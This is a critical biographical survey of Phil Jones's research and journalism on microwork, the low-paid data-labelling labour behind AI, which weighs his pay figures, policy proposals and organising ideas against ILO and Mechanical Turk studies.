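# Phil Jones: researcher and writer on platform labour and the human work behind AI

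## From a doctorate at Sussex to a first study of microwork, to 2020

Phil Jones is a British researcher who studies microwork, which consists of short online tasks, such as labelling an image or transcribing a clip, that pay a few cents each. Much of this work helps train and correct AI systems. Jones is best known for his book on the subject, *Work Without the Worker* (2021). He works at Autonomy, a think tank that studies the future of work. Its *Our team* page lists him as a senior researcher with expertise in precarious work, "clickwork" (another name for microwork) and the policies that affect them.

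Jones began publishing before he finished his PhD at the University of Sussex. The London Review of Books contributor page *Phil Jones* lists him as a research affiliate at Autonomy, and other early author notes also describe him as a PhD researcher at Sussex. None of these notes gives the thesis title, the department or the year of the degree, and web searches turn up no copy of the thesis.

His early journalism covered more than microwork. Eight days before the general election of December 2019, a Phil Jones wrote about the Labour Party's manifesto for the left-wing site Novara Media. He is very probably the same man, since a later author note in Nonprofit Quarterly, *Phil Jones*, lists Novara among the Autonomy researcher's regular outlets. *Austerity Was an Attack on Our Self-Esteem. We Deserve Better* (Jones, 2019) used Quentin Crisp's remark that the British would rather be right than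 happy to explain why the manifesto, with its promise of a four-day week, had met with disbelief.

Jones wrote two posts for the London Review of Books blog in 2020. The first, in July, was about Maurice Podro, the last survivor of the 43 Group, which fought Oswald Mosley's fascists in London after the war. The second, in September, was about the use of disease metaphors to describe laid-off workers. He cited the Labour Exchanges Act of 1909, whose proposer in the House of Lords spoke of unemployment as an illness in need of a cure. The illness was then seen as society's, and only recently, Jones wrote, have people come to treat unemployment as a disease of the individual. His first study of microwork also came out that September.

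### Autonomy and the post-work idea

Will Stronge, now Autonomy's chief executive, and Kyle Lewis, a director, co-founded the think tank in 2017. It publishes research, helps organisations cut working hours, and is an accredited four-day-week employer. Its politics are "post-work", meaning that society should depend less on paid jobs, through shorter hours and income that does not come from an employer.

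The founders took much of this from the American political theorist Kathi Weeks. Stronge told Common Wealth, another British think tank, that he found her book *The Problem with Work* in a charity shop in Bath in about 2013 but didn't read it for a few years. Weeks now sits on Autonomy's advisory board, as does Nick Srnicek, who wrote *Inventing the Future* (2015) with Alex Williams. That book is the best-known British statement of the position. It demands full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income, and an end to the belief that paid work is what gives a person worth.

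Srnicek and Williams base part of their case on the Marxist idea of a surplus population, people outside the formal labour market who live by irregular or informal work. If that group is growing, a welfare system built around the full-time job fails more people each year. *Demanding a Post-Work World*, a reply published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, shares the goal of a post-work society but calls the anti-capitalist way of looking at the world "difficult to get behind".

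Autonomy made a more practical contribution in 2019 with *The Shorter Working Week*, a report arguing for fewer hours without a loss of pay. Stronge and Guizzo Archela explain the reasoning in *Exploring our latent potential*: in a rich economy, freedom means little to someone who has neither time nor an income, and a great many people are short of both.

The sociologist Paul Thompson (2020) complained in *Capitalism, Technology and Work* that the left had taken up basic income in place of an agenda of saving and improving jobs. In *Activism, refusal, expertise*, a Sussex doctoral thesis with a case study of the think tank Autonomy, Harrison (2023) asked whether Autonomy's supposedly radical proposals borrow the language of the neoliberalism they oppose.

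Microwork is mostly a problem for the first of the four demands. In an essay for Autonomy, Lewis (2020) described two camps on the left. "Maximalists" expect AI to transform production and perhaps open a way out of capitalism. "Minimalists" think talk of automation is mostly hype that serves to discipline workers, and they favour the writer Astra Taylor's word "fauxtomation" for technology that disguises the real conditions of the work. Lewis wanted governments to subsidise labour-saving machines, along with a shorter week and a guaranteed income floor. But if the machines depend on a large number of badly paid people labelling data, some of the labour that automation appears to save is still being done by people, only less visibly. Jones studied those people's pay and conditions in 2020.

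### One task, from requester to payment

In a 2021 interview with Jacobin, Jones named Google, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft among the companies that need this labour. His examples of the tasks were annotating faces for facial recognition and annotating images that direct autonomous drones.

A company has 10,000 aerial photographs. Its software will learn to recognise roads from examples, so somebody first has to mark the roads by hand, a task called data labelling. The company, known as the requester, posts the job on a microwork platform, a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk that passes tasks from clients to workers and takes a cut. The requester offers 5 cents a photograph, sets a time limit, and may restrict the job to workers whose past results clients have mostly accepted.

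A worker finds this task in the list of open tasks, reads the instructions, traces the roads and submits the result. The requester, or a program acting for it, then accepts or rejects the work. If the work is accepted, the worker gets 5 cents and the platform charges a commission, which on Mechanical Turk has commonly been a fifth of the reward, or 1 cent here. If it is rejected, the worker gets nothing, but the requester still has the marked-up photograph.

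The whole set costs the company $600. A worker who finishes one photograph a minute makes $3.00 an hour, as long as another is always waiting and nobody rejects their work.

### "Rethinking Microwork"

Jones's study is a chapter called "Rethinking Microwork" in *Platforming Equality*, a collection of policy essays on the digital economy that Autonomy published in September 2020. He first distinguishes two types of platform. On a "crude crowd" platform, the requester opens a task to a large, mostly unvetted group of workers, who earn about $2 to $3 an hour. A "curated crowd" platform selects its workers before clients can reach them, and pays about $7 to $9 an hour. Similar workers may therefore earn roughly three times as much on one platform as on another.

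He takes his figures for overall pay from a table by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, which surveyed workers on several platforms. Across all of them in 2017, the median worker earned $3.00 per hour of paid time, or $2.16 per hour when unpaid time was included.

The gap between those two figures is the time that goes on looking for tasks, taking unpaid qualification tests and checking whether a client is honest. Medians do not divide neatly, but a single worker who sat at both of them would be putting in about 23 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. This makes $2.16 the better number for most purposes. An office worker's hourly wage already covers the minutes between one job and the next, so comparing it with the $3.00 figure flatters the platforms. (Neither figure says much about living standards without knowing where the worker lives, and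 the ILO's respondents were spread over many countries.)

Jones complains about wage theft as well as low prices. By wage theft he means non-payment or underpayment for work that somebody has done, and he identifies three ways it happens.

The first is the time limit. The requester decides how long a task may take, and a worker who runs over is not paid for the time spent. If the requester misjudged how difficult the task was, the worker still bears the whole loss.

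The second is payment by majority. A requester often gives the same item to several workers, treats the most common answer as correct, and pays only the people who gave it. This is a sensible form of quality control, since the requester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. As a way of deciding who gets paid, it works tolerably on easy items and badly on hard ones. Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question independently. If each is right 90% of the time, a worker with the correct answer goes unpaid only when both of the others are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. If the question is hard and each is right only 60% of the time, a worker with the correct answer goes unpaid 16% of the time, while a worker with the wrong answer gets paid 64% of the time. The rule therefore works badly on ambiguous images and unfamiliar accents, the items for which a company most needs people.

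The third route is that nobody checks the requester. A client can reject good work and keep it, and the platform has little reason to intervene, because clients bring in the money. The worker tracing roads earns about $2.16 an hour once the 23 unpaid minutes are counted, and would earn about $1.95 if the requester refused one photograph in ten. The three routes show only how unfair rejection can happen. A later survey of British workers that Jones helped to write has more on how common it is.

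### Remedies on the platform

Jones's first group of remedies would change how platforms run, and each addresses a particular fault. He wants requesters to pay for every completed task, which would close the second and third routes. He wants workers to be able to rate requesters, since requesters can already see a worker's record of accepted and rejected tasks. He also wants a messaging system for workers to talk to one another, and a finder's fee, which is the only one of these remedies that addresses the unpaid time spent searching.

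Workers on Mechanical Turk were already reviewing clients through Turkopticon, a browser extension that the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built. But workers had to install it themselves, and Amazon could ignore their reviews. A rating on the platform itself would reach newcomers, who presumably need it most.

Payment for every completed task is the most valuable of these proposals to workers, but the hardest to run, because some people click at random. A requester obliged to pay them would probably test workers first or move to a platform that does, so there would be fewer crude crowds and more curated ones. Workers who passed the tests would earn much more, but others would lose the one advantage of crude-crowd platforms, that almost anyone can start today.

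Messaging may matter more than this in the long run, though it seems minor by comparison. Microworkers work alone and mostly don't know who else is on the same job. Without a way to find each other, they can't compare rejections, let alone refuse a task together.

### One legal category of "worker"

The second group of remedies requires Parliament to legislate. British law divides working people into three groups: employees; "workers", who have fewer rights but are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday; and the self-employed, who have hardly any rights. Platforms generally treat microworkers as self-employed. Jones would merge the first two groups into a single legal category of "worker" and include microworkers in it.

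Labour had already promised a single worker status "covering all but the genuinely self-employed" in the 2019 election. *Work Doesn't Have to Get Worse* (2019), an unsigned article in the Labour-left magazine Tribune, backed the pledge, arguing that bogus self-employment had robbed platform workers of contracts and rights. It also listed microwork among the things that would not have spread so far if Conservative governments had left the unions alone. Labour lost that election, but by September 2020 Jones was carrying its policy forward. He was also proposing ways to make existing jobs better, which Thompson had accused post-work writers of neglecting.

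He adds a data dividend, a payment that would return to people part of what companies earn from the data they produce. This would appeal to microworkers because the worker who marks a road gets 5 cents once, while the company may use the label for years. The dividend is hard to price because one label among 10,000 is worth almost nothing alone and nobody can say which labels made the software work. A flat payment out of a general tax would avoid this problem and would resemble a small basic income.

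### National insurance on the whole bill

His most concrete proposal concerns national insurance, the British payroll tax that pays for the state pension and some benefits. In 2020 an employer paid 13.8% of each employee's earnings above £732 a month. Because of that threshold, employers would owe little of this tax on microwork even if the law counted every microworker as an employee.

Suppose a requester pays out £20,000 in a month to 1,000 people, an average of £20 each. Nobody comes anywhere near £732, so under the ordinary rules the requester owes nothing. Jones would charge the 13.8% on the total instead, however little each person earned:

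£20,000 × 0.138 = £2,760

A conventional employer makes a useful comparison. A firm that paid the same £20,000 to ten employees, £2,000 each, would in 2020 have owed 13.8% of £1,268 for each of them, or about £1,750 in all, leaving aside reliefs for small firms. So the proposal does more than close a loophole. Because it has no threshold, it would make the crowd of 1,000 more expensive to tax than the staff of ten, by about £1,000 a month. Someone who thinks that breaking up jobs into fragments does social harm will see that as a merit. Someone who only wants equal treatment would have to build some allowance back in. (The employer rate has been 15% since April 2025, which would bring the bill to £3,000.)

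The money would go to the state, not to the 1,000 people. An employer's contributions alone do not earn anyone a pension, and a person on £20 a month earns far too little for it to count towards one. Unless the government also changed those rules, microworkers would gain only what everybody gains from a better-funded system, and they might lose a little if requesters cut pay to cover the tax.

### What a minimum wage would do

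Worker status brings a right to the minimum wage, and Jones concedes that this could make much of the outsourcing unviable.

The figures support his view. In September 2020 the British minimum wage for people aged 25 and over was £8.72 an hour, about $11.30 at the time. That is roughly a quarter to three-fifths more than the curated crowd was getting, an increase many requesters could perhaps absorb, but more than five times the ILO's median of $2.16. British law also has a formula for piecework, which divides the number of pieces an average worker completes in an hour by 1.2, to cover slower workers, and then divides the minimum wage by the result. For the photographs, 60 an hour becomes 50, and £8.72 divided by 50 is about 17p, or 23 cents, per photograph, compared with the 5 cents the company was paying. Its set of 10,000 would cost more than $2,700 instead of $600, including the platform's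 commission.

Some requesters would pay that. Others would label fewer images, use software, or send the task to people in countries where the British minimum doesn't apply. At a little over five times the price, microworkers in Britain would earn as much in total as before only if requesters still bought at least about a fifth of the hours. Even then, the gains would go to the people who kept the work, and the others would lose all their earnings from it.

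This is a nuisance for someone who labels images for pocket money, but much worse for a person who took up microwork because illness, caring for a relative or a lack of local jobs ruled out anything else. Losing a terrible wage of $2.16 an hour does not get that person a better one. The remedies on the platform itself carry less of this risk, since paying for work of acceptable quality that requesters now reject costs far less than a fivefold rise in pay. A minimum wage is safe for people who depend on microwork only if they have another income when the tasks disappear, and a data dividend of unknown size is a poor substitute. The chapter's case for a minimum wage therefore depends on the rest of Autonomy's programme, above all the guaranteed income floor that Lewis had called for four months earlier.

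## The argument of Work Without the Worker, 2021

Verso published *Work Without the Worker: Labour in the Age of Platform Capitalism* in 2021. The Wellcome Collection catalogue lists it at 134 pages, with five chapters, from "The Surplus of Silicon Valley" to "Wageless Struggle". Jones's 2020 study was mostly about how to make microwork fairer, while the book tries to explain why so many people accept such work. Its explanation starts in manufacturing, decades before data labelling began.

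### From overcapacity to subemployment

Jones set out the economic argument most compactly in his 2021 interview with Jacobin. From the 1970s, manufacturers could make more than they could sell (overcapacity). Competition forced them to cut costs, many moved production to countries with cheaper labour, and countries such as the United States and Britain lost factory jobs. The displaced workers went into services, where productivity grows much more slowly. A factory that doubles its output per worker can cut prices and sell more, but a café has little scope to do this, so it competes largely by holding down wages and hours. Jones takes this account from the economic historian Aaron Benanav, whose *Automation and the Future of Work* attributes the weak demand for labour to slow growth rather than robots.

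The supply of labour was rising at the same time. Communist and formerly colonised countries opened their labour markets, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund pressed poorer countries to deregulate and shrink their public services. Many people who lost farm or public-sector work ended up in informal jobs.

This did not lead to mass unemployment, since most people cannot afford to go without work for long and instead accept fewer hours, worse pay or less security. Jones calls this "subemployment", work so scarce, insecure or badly paid that it barely differs from having no job. Most subemployed people are not counted in unemployment figures, because under the usual international definition anyone who does one hour of paid work in a week is employed. In Jones's account, the subemployed and the informal workers of poorer countries form a single global surplus population, and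 their competition for work keeps wages down everywhere.

Platforms sell this labour to technology firms in very small pieces. Jones gives the example of a company that would once have hired a professional translator, with a minimum wage and access to a union, but can now split the text among forty people and let them go within the hour. In *The hidden exploitation powering artificial intelligence*, an interview by Amelia Horgan for Huck magazine, he compared microworkers to the people whom the sociologist Jan Breman calls "wage hunters and gatherers", who get by in cities like Mumbai on many tiny jobs each day. Jones sees microwork as more informal work, done on a screen, although the World Bank has promoted it as a way out of informal poverty.

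The workers' wish for more work is better evidence for this than the growth of the platforms. Cheap internet access and technology companies' demand for labelled data would have brought people to the platforms even if good jobs were plentiful, though presumably at higher pay. For *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (2018), Berg, Furrer and colleagues surveyed 3,500 people in 75 countries on behalf of the ILO. As a theory of subemployment predicts, 88% wanted more microwork, and over 60% wanted more work of other kinds.

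Other answers fit less well. Only about 32% relied on microwork as their main income, and 57% had a university degree. "Surplus humanity", a phrase Jones borrows from the writer Mike Davis, suits the prisoners and refugees in his book better than it suits most of these respondents, who look more like underemployed graduates. (An English-language survey on five commercial platforms probably reached few prisoners or refugees.)

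### From wage to wager

Jones describes microwork as a move "from wage to wager" because a client can reject finished work without paying for it. The phrase is also the title of Niels van Doorn's chapter in *Platforming Equality*, the collection that includes Jones's 2020 study.

In one of his examples of this bet, a requester advertises a task at $1 for 15 minutes, or $4 an hour, but it really takes 30. The worker discovers this after 15 minutes and will earn nothing by giving up. Finishing will bring in $1 for another 15 minutes, which is $4 an hour again, so it makes sense to carry on. The worker ends up with $2 an hour, even though each decision was reasonable at the time.

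*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) provides good data on how often workers lose such bets. The data come from a browser plug-in that recorded 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. Requesters rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the plug-in captured. But workers abandoned 12.8% of all tasks before submitting them, and those tasks took up 45,778 of the 143,981 hours recorded, or 32%. Some of that time may not have been spent working, because the plug-in started timing when a worker accepted a task and would have counted a lunch break as work.

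On Mechanical Turk, workers mostly gamble on whether a task is worth finishing. Rejection may be rare there partly because workers fear it. Requesters often exclude anyone whose approval rate is below 95%, so a worker in doubt may do better to abandon a task and lose a few minutes. Rejection is a much bigger risk on other platforms. Berg and colleagues found average rejection rates of 15% on Clickworker and 14% on CrowdFlower among experienced workers. Jones's claim that payment has become discretionary is roughly right in practice. Mechanical Turk's terms have prohibited requesters from rejecting work without good cause since October 2017, but workers have no obvious way to enforce this.

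### Working without knowing what for

The fourth chapter, "Grave Work", is about secrecy. Jones writes that a tailor in Bangladesh may not know which company will sell a shirt, but does know that it is a shirt. By contrast, someone who transcribes a recording of an Irish accent may have no idea that it will train a chatbot to take fast-food orders.

His main case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to sort drone footage automatically and help the military identify targets. Google, the contractor, used the microwork platform Figure Eight (now part of Appen) to find people to mark objects in images from the footage. The workers could not see who the client was, and the aerial pictures of towns did not reveal the work's military purpose. Jones also cites a study by the sociologists Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville, who interviewed people labelling roads and tracks for self-driving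 cars. Some thought they were helping to make a video game, and others believed they were taking part in a census of racetracks.

Several layers of companies can stand between a worker and a client. A person may believe they work for the site YSense when YSense is recruiting for Appen, which is hosting tasks for Google. Non-disclosure agreements add to the confusion. Jones sees this as a question of consent, since people can end up helping to build facial recognition or military systems without having agreed to it.

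Jones sees commercial reasons, beyond the fear of strikes, for platforms to keep workers from contacting one another. If thousands of workers could compare notes, they might expose a confidential project, and they would make it harder for a start-up to present itself as a technology company. Jones quotes the researcher Lilly Irani's argument that investors offer technology companies better terms than they offer suppliers of labour.

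Workers aren't completely isolated. Depending on the platform, between 28% and 60% of those in the ILO survey had used worker-run forums and social media to get advice or follow discussions. The ILO team recommends a rule that platforms tell workers who their customers are and what the work is for, which would address the problem of consent much more directly than anything in Jones's 2020 list of remedies.

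### Training a replacement

Jones argues that microworkers may be putting themselves and others out of work. People who label speech for a restaurant chatbot, for example, are helping to replace whoever takes the orders now. His best example of the threat to microworkers' own jobs is content moderation, which Google and Facebook have openly said they want to automate.

Jones also argues that the real purpose of Mechanical Turk is to supply data to Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing arm. Amazon's cut of the transactions is trivial beside its other revenue, but the platform's terms and conditions let Amazon keep the content of tasks and the finished work and use them to improve its "machine learning related products and services". A short translation task, for instance, could help to improve Amazon Translate.

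The terms allow Amazon to do this, but they don't show that it does, or that it keeps the platform open for that reason. Jones also writes that every completed task sends Amazon a precise record of how the worker did it, including how long it took and when the worker logged in. The passage he quotes covers only the content and the product of the work. Amazon could easily collect the rest, but he needs other evidence to show that it does, and that it feeds the results into its warehouse software. He was more careful with Jacobin, saying only that Amazon might find something useful in the data.

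This argument is in some tension with what he told Horgan, that companies would need workers until someone built a general form of AI, and that there was no evidence anyone ever would. Both can be true if machines take over particular tasks while new tasks keep appearing. But his claim about the lack of evidence has held up poorly, because today's general-purpose models handle many kinds of task that each needed a separate system in 2021. This makes his warning about replacement more plausible than it was when he wrote it.

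### Three figures

Jones (2021), in *The Mechanical Turk*, an extract from the book on Verso's website, gives three figures that matter to the argument.

Jones estimates that about 20 million people do microwork, a figure best read as a rough order of magnitude. He says that no precise figure exists and suggests the number may be much higher, since Clickworker alone claims over 2 million users and the Chinese platform Zhubajie over 12 million. But registered accounts are a poor guide because many are probably dormant. Almost half of the ILO's respondents had also used more than one platform in the previous month, so adding up the platforms' totals counts the same people repeatedly. Jones also reports that up to 5% of working-age people in the UK use these sites every week. That would be around 2 million people, a tenth of his world total in one rich country, which is hard to reconcile with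 his view that most of the work happens in the Global South.

The second figure, that 36% of workers in an ILO survey regularly worked seven days a week, is correct. Jones uses it to support the claim that microwork is a full-time job for many people, but it doesn't fully support that claim, because someone can work every day for only an hour or two. The average respondent spent 24.5 hours a week on microwork. The share who relied on it as their main income, 32%, would have been better evidence. Only 8% of respondents said they did tasks connected with training AI, while 65% answered surveys or took part in experiments. The 8% figure is probably too low because, as Jones says in "Grave Work", people who transcribe audio often don't know what it is for. Even so, the survey describes microworkers in general much better than it describes the people who train AI.

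The third is that the average worker on Mechanical Turk earns less than $2 an hour. Jones's source is probably Hara and colleagues, who found a median of $1.77 and a mean of $3.13, which a few high earners can pull far above the median. "Average" usually suggests the mean, but Jones's sentence is true only of the median. The median also depends on how working time is counted. The $1.77 figure counts the same minutes twice when a worker has accepted several tasks at once. Correcting for this gives $2.11, or $1.99 if short gaps between tasks also count as work.

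The ILO survey gives a very different picture of American workers on the same platform. All the figures below include unpaid time.

| Workers on Mechanical Turk | Median hourly pay | Mean hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues, all countries, 2014–2017 | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| Berg and colleagues, United States, 2017 | $5.63 | $6.54 |
| Berg and colleagues, India, 2017 | $1.67 | $2.53 |

Nationality could explain some of the gap, since the plug-in did not record where people lived. But for the ILO's two means to average out to $3.13, about 85% of the plug-in's users would need to have been Indian, whereas Indians made up roughly 18% of workers on the platform in 2017.

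The rest of the gap probably comes from who took part and how the researchers measured time. The ILO's American respondents spent about 33 hours a week on Mechanical Turk and had presumably learned which tasks to avoid, whereas half of the plug-in's users logged about six hours or less in total. The ILO also asked people to estimate their own hours and earnings, and they may have forgotten time spent on tasks that earned them nothing. The plug-in, by contrast, overcounts working time because it includes every minute that an abandoned task stayed open. Excluding abandoned tasks would raise pay across its whole dataset by about 47%.

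A regular American worker in 2017 therefore probably earned well over $2 an hour, though 64% of those in the ILO survey still made less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Jones's low figure is about right for Indian workers and for people who tried the site briefly. He also says that such pay leaves workers on "the edge of survival", and he told Jacobin that these sites pay below subsistence by the standards of almost every country. The ILO's figures don't support such a general claim. Adjusted for the cost of living, median pay on Mechanical Turk was about the same in India as in the United States. But one in five respondents, and 42% of those in Africa, lived in households whose income did not cover basic needs.

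### Organising a workforce that cannot meet

Jones is sympathetic to Turkopticon, a browser extension for reviewing requesters, but he points out that earlier attempts to organise on Mechanical Turk failed quickly, partly because they depended on the platform to verify who was a worker.

Jones thinks microworkers would have great power if they could act together. He suggests that Facebook might have to shut its site if its moderators stopped work for two weeks, and that Google searches would get noticeably worse if the people who rate the results stopped.

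Jones's own argument about surplus population weakens his case here, because a strike works when the employer cannot find replacements, and a surplus population supplies them. The ILO's respondents did 24.5 hours of microwork a week and wanted 11.6 more. On those numbers, if about three in ten of them went on strike, the others could cover the lost hours without working longer than they wished to. Moderators and search raters have a better chance of striking successfully than people who tag photographs, because a client would presumably need time to train their replacements.

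Jones also considers data sabotage, in which workers would agree to do their tasks badly and so spoil the data that technology companies depend on. He offers it as a scenario, not advice, and told Horgan it was "quite problematic" because platforms would remove workers who tried it, or the workers' ratings would collapse.

Sabotage is harder still when workers are paid only if their answer matches the majority. Suppose three workers label each image, one worker in ten is a saboteur, all the saboteurs give the same wrong answer, and everyone else is right. The wrong answer wins on fewer than 3% of images, and a saboteur goes unpaid 81% of the time. If half the workforce were saboteurs, the wrong answer would win half the time, but the platforms' design makes that much coordination nearly impossible.

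Jones offers few other tactics. He told Jacobin that it would be "somewhat condescending" for him to come up with a strategy and that workers should decide for themselves. This is a respectable position for someone who doesn't do the work, but it leaves largely unexplained how microworkers could use the power he says they have.

### "Beyond the wage"

Jones is much more definite about where he would like this to lead. In an interview with DigiLabour, a Brazilian site about platform work, he called for "a future beyond the wage", with a basic income, more free time and a fair distribution of work and leisure. He argued that microwork points that way because it shows how badly wages now support people. He added that microworkers spend more time looking for paid work than doing it. This is wrong for most of them. The ILO's respondents averaged 18.6 paid hours a week and 6.2 unpaid. But his argument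 doesn't depend on this claim, since people who can't get enough paid hours have a problem however they spend the rest of their time.

Thompson, the sociologist who had criticised post-work politics the year before, thinks basic income answers two crises that do not exist. Post-work writers say that automation is destroying jobs and that people have stopped caring about their work. Thompson replied that employment was at record levels, that technology mostly changes jobs rather than abolishing them, and that most people find something to value in what they do. His evidence on automation comes from the 2010s and is much weaker now.

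This criticism also mostly does not apply to Jones, who blames slow growth rather than machines for the surplus of workers. Record employment does not refute a theory of subemployment, because the subemployed count as employed. Thompson also complained that post-work writers ignore informal work in the Global South, but this book discusses it.

Jones and Thompson disagree mainly about why bad jobs exist. Thompson accepts that underemployment and insecurity are serious problems, but he attributes them to choices by employers and governments, which stronger unions, better regulation and limits on shareholder power could reverse. If Jones is right that the economy needs too little labour, regulation will improve the jobs that survive but won't help the people left without one. Microwork strongly supports Jones's view, since a fivefold rise in its price would probably eliminate much of it. But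 employers cannot send nursing or warehouse work to another country in seconds, so microwork is a weak guide to those jobs, and Thompson's remedies look better there.

The economist David Spencer (2026) makes a different objection in *Envisioning the Future of Work*. He argues that post-work writers treat work as nothing but a burden, and so overlook the chance to use technology to make it better as well as shorter. He finds both aims in Karl Marx and William Morris.

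Most of the ILO's respondents said that they were satisfied with microwork, but this is weak support for Spencer against Jones, because Spencer himself warns that people may report satisfaction with a poor job when they are comparing it with unemployment. Jones is also closer to Spencer than the slogan about wages suggests. He told Horgan that he wanted people to work less and to have more say over the jobs they do and what those jobs are for. In his chapter on secrecy, he also assumes that work is more than a way to get money, since otherwise it would hardly matter that workers cannot tell what they are building.

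Spencer also doubts that post-work ideas can win political support, and notes that their influence on the Labour Party faded after Jeremy Corbyn's leadership. Jones's hopes depend on unions joining forces with other movements, especially the climate movement. A more practical difficulty is that the surplus population he describes is global, while a basic income normally comes from a national government. A British basic income would help microworkers in Britain turn down bad tasks, but it would do nothing for those in Kenya or Venezuela, whose governments have far less money to fund their own.

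## Journalism, interviews and reviews, 2021 onwards

An author note on Science Focus lists the Guardian, the London Review of Books, the New Statesman and Novara Media among the outlets Jones regularly writes for, and other notes add openDemocracy. In June 2021, a few months before the book came out, he wrote *Silicon Telepathy*, a London Review blog post about Elon Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink. Musk had claimed that speech would be obsolete in ten years and that people would then talk only for sentimental reasons. Jones replied that this is persuasive only to someone who thinks the sole purpose of language is smooth communication.

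That autumn he turned to a more familiar promise, that machines were about to take over ordinary jobs.

### The till-free shop in Hackney

Jones's *Big tech's push for automation hides the grim reality of 'microwork'* appeared in the Guardian on 27 October 2021. It opens in an Amazon Fresh shop in Hackney, London, where customers pick up their shopping and walk out without paying at a till. Jones mentions burger-grilling robots and a forecast that half of all work tasks could be at risk of automation by 2025. He points out that forecasters said much the same after the 2008 crash, but microwork grew instead. Some of the Venezuelans who labelled street scenes for self-driving cars in 2018 made less than $30 a week.

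Jones uses the shop in Hackney as an example of a technology that looks automatic, then moves on to data labelling in general. He doesn't claim that anybody was watching the shoppers there, but the example was probably better than he knew. In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the system in these shops, Just Walk Out, relied on more than 1,000 people in India who watched and labelled video. According to its report, people had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, while Amazon's target was 50.

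Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said the workers mainly annotated video to improve the software and did not watch shoppers live, and that they checked purchases only in the small minority of visits when the software couldn't determine with confidence what someone had taken.

Both sides therefore agree that people labelled the video used to train the software, and Jones's article relies on no more than that. The number of reviews matters for a stronger claim, like the one he made that October in Tribune's *Work Without the Worker* interview, that companies had not really automated the work of supervisors and managers, only outsourced it as microwork. Amazon had done something similar with cashiers' work if people reviewed 700 sales in 1,000, but if they reviewed only 50, software would be doing most of the job. The reviewers may also not have been microworkers in Jones's sense, since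 Amazon described them as its own "associates", which suggests regular staff.

The book contains a useful test for cases like this: a technology spreads only if it costs less than employing people. *Big Tech's Algorithms Are Built With Invisible Labor* (2022), a review in Jacobin, quotes this test with approval. In 2024 Amazon removed Just Walk Out from its American Fresh supermarkets and switched to trolleys that scan the shopping, although it kept the system in some smaller shops and went on selling it to other retailers.

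Jones wrote in the Guardian article that about 15% of tasks on "one major platform" go unpaid. Amazon replied in the same article that requesters on Mechanical Turk reject less than 1% of tasks, and that most workers see the site as part-time work or a paid hobby. The 15% is the ILO's figure for Clickworker, but the article doesn't name Clickworker and is mostly about Mechanical Turk, so many readers will have thought the figure referred to Mechanical Turk.

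Jones ends by extending the argument to office workers. He writes that meetings on Zoom and Teams send data to Amazon and Microsoft, and that the purpose of work is increasingly to show robots how to do it. He gives no example of a firm that had trained software on its employees' calls, and he admits that what happens to the data is a mystery. He had better grounds for a related proposal in his interview with Horgan, where he said there was no longer a good argument against treating social media platforms as public utilities. That proposal rests on people's dependence on the platforms, which the pandemic had made obvious.

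### Payment in gift cards

An article in the left-wing magazine Roar gives more detail on how microworkers lose money. ZNetwork's repost has no byline, but several sentences match Jones's interview with Jacobin almost word for word, so he very probably wrote the article.

Much of the article covers what happens after a requester accepts the work. Some platforms hold a new worker's earnings for as long as 30 days, or until the balance reaches a set minimum. If the platform closes the account before then, the worker can lose everything in it, and a change of address or bank details is sometimes enough to raise suspicion. Other sites don't pay in money. Swagbucks has paid in Walmart coupons and Starbucks vouchers, and Picoworkers in Amazon gift cards and cryptocurrency.

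Mechanical Turk offered bank transfers in most European countries, but workers in Botswana, Qatar and South Africa could get only Amazon gift cards. The article compares this to a company town, where an employer pays in tokens that only its own shop accepts. The comparison is good, and it points to a weakness in the usual wage figures, which may count gift cards at face value. If a worker in Botswana earns $2.00 an hour in gift cards but can sell them for only 80% of their value, the real wage is $1.60, before any cost of finding a buyer.

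The article wrongly calls Mechanical Turk the only platform for which anyone had calculated wages. The ILO had published figures for five platforms in 2018.

### Data work in refugee camps

Rest of World, a site that covers technology outside the West, published Jones's *Refugees help power machine learning advances at Microsoft, Facebook, and Amazon* in September 2021. The notes to *The Poorly Paid Workers Powering Automation w/ Phil Jones*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, describe the piece as an excerpt.

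The text, which a user called Luther12 reposted on a Kenyan forum, begins with a woman in Dadaab, a vast refugee camp in Kenya. She crosses the camp to a hut lined with computers, where a day's work might be labelling videos, transcribing audio or showing an algorithm which photographs contain cats. Jones then describes Syrians in the Shatila camp in Lebanon, who work at night to suit clients in other time zones. They label the houses, shops and cars in footage of cities. He suggests that the footage may show the streets they fled, and that drones trained on it may one day bomb those streets.

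Technology companies rarely deal with the camps directly. Jones told DigiLabour that intermediaries such as Sama and CloudFactory set up the programmes, a business known as "impact sourcing". They bring in computers and broadband, train refugees in basic data work, and help contract out their labour. Sama, whose motto was "Give work, not aid", also recruited refugees to work on Mechanical Turk, according to the excerpt.

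Jones concedes that microwork is safer than the worst informal jobs and sometimes pays better. But he thinks these programmes seek out desperate people because such people are in no position to protest, and he compares the programmes to American prison labour. The comparison is partly fair because Kenya has long restricted refugees' freedom to leave the camps and take ordinary jobs, although nobody sentences them to do microwork. Those restrictions would shut refugees out of most jobs even in a booming economy, so Dadaab is an awkward example of Jones's surplus population, which he blames on weak demand for labour.

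The evidence is also thin. Jones told DigiLabour that there was very little recent information on which camps the companies operated in or what they paid, partly because the companies had stopped publishing reports on their work. He complained that the business press had mostly repeated their publicity, and he called for a proper journalistic investigation. He doesn't give the name, employer or wage of the woman in Dadaab, or say when she was working. She is best read as an illustration, and the excerpt would have been more honest if it had included his caveat about the lack of information.

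Jones writes that Venezuelans labelled more than 75% of the data for self-driving cars in 2018. MIT Technology Review later reported that Venezuelans made up a similar share of the workforces of two platforms, Hive and Spare5. This much narrower claim is probably the correct one.

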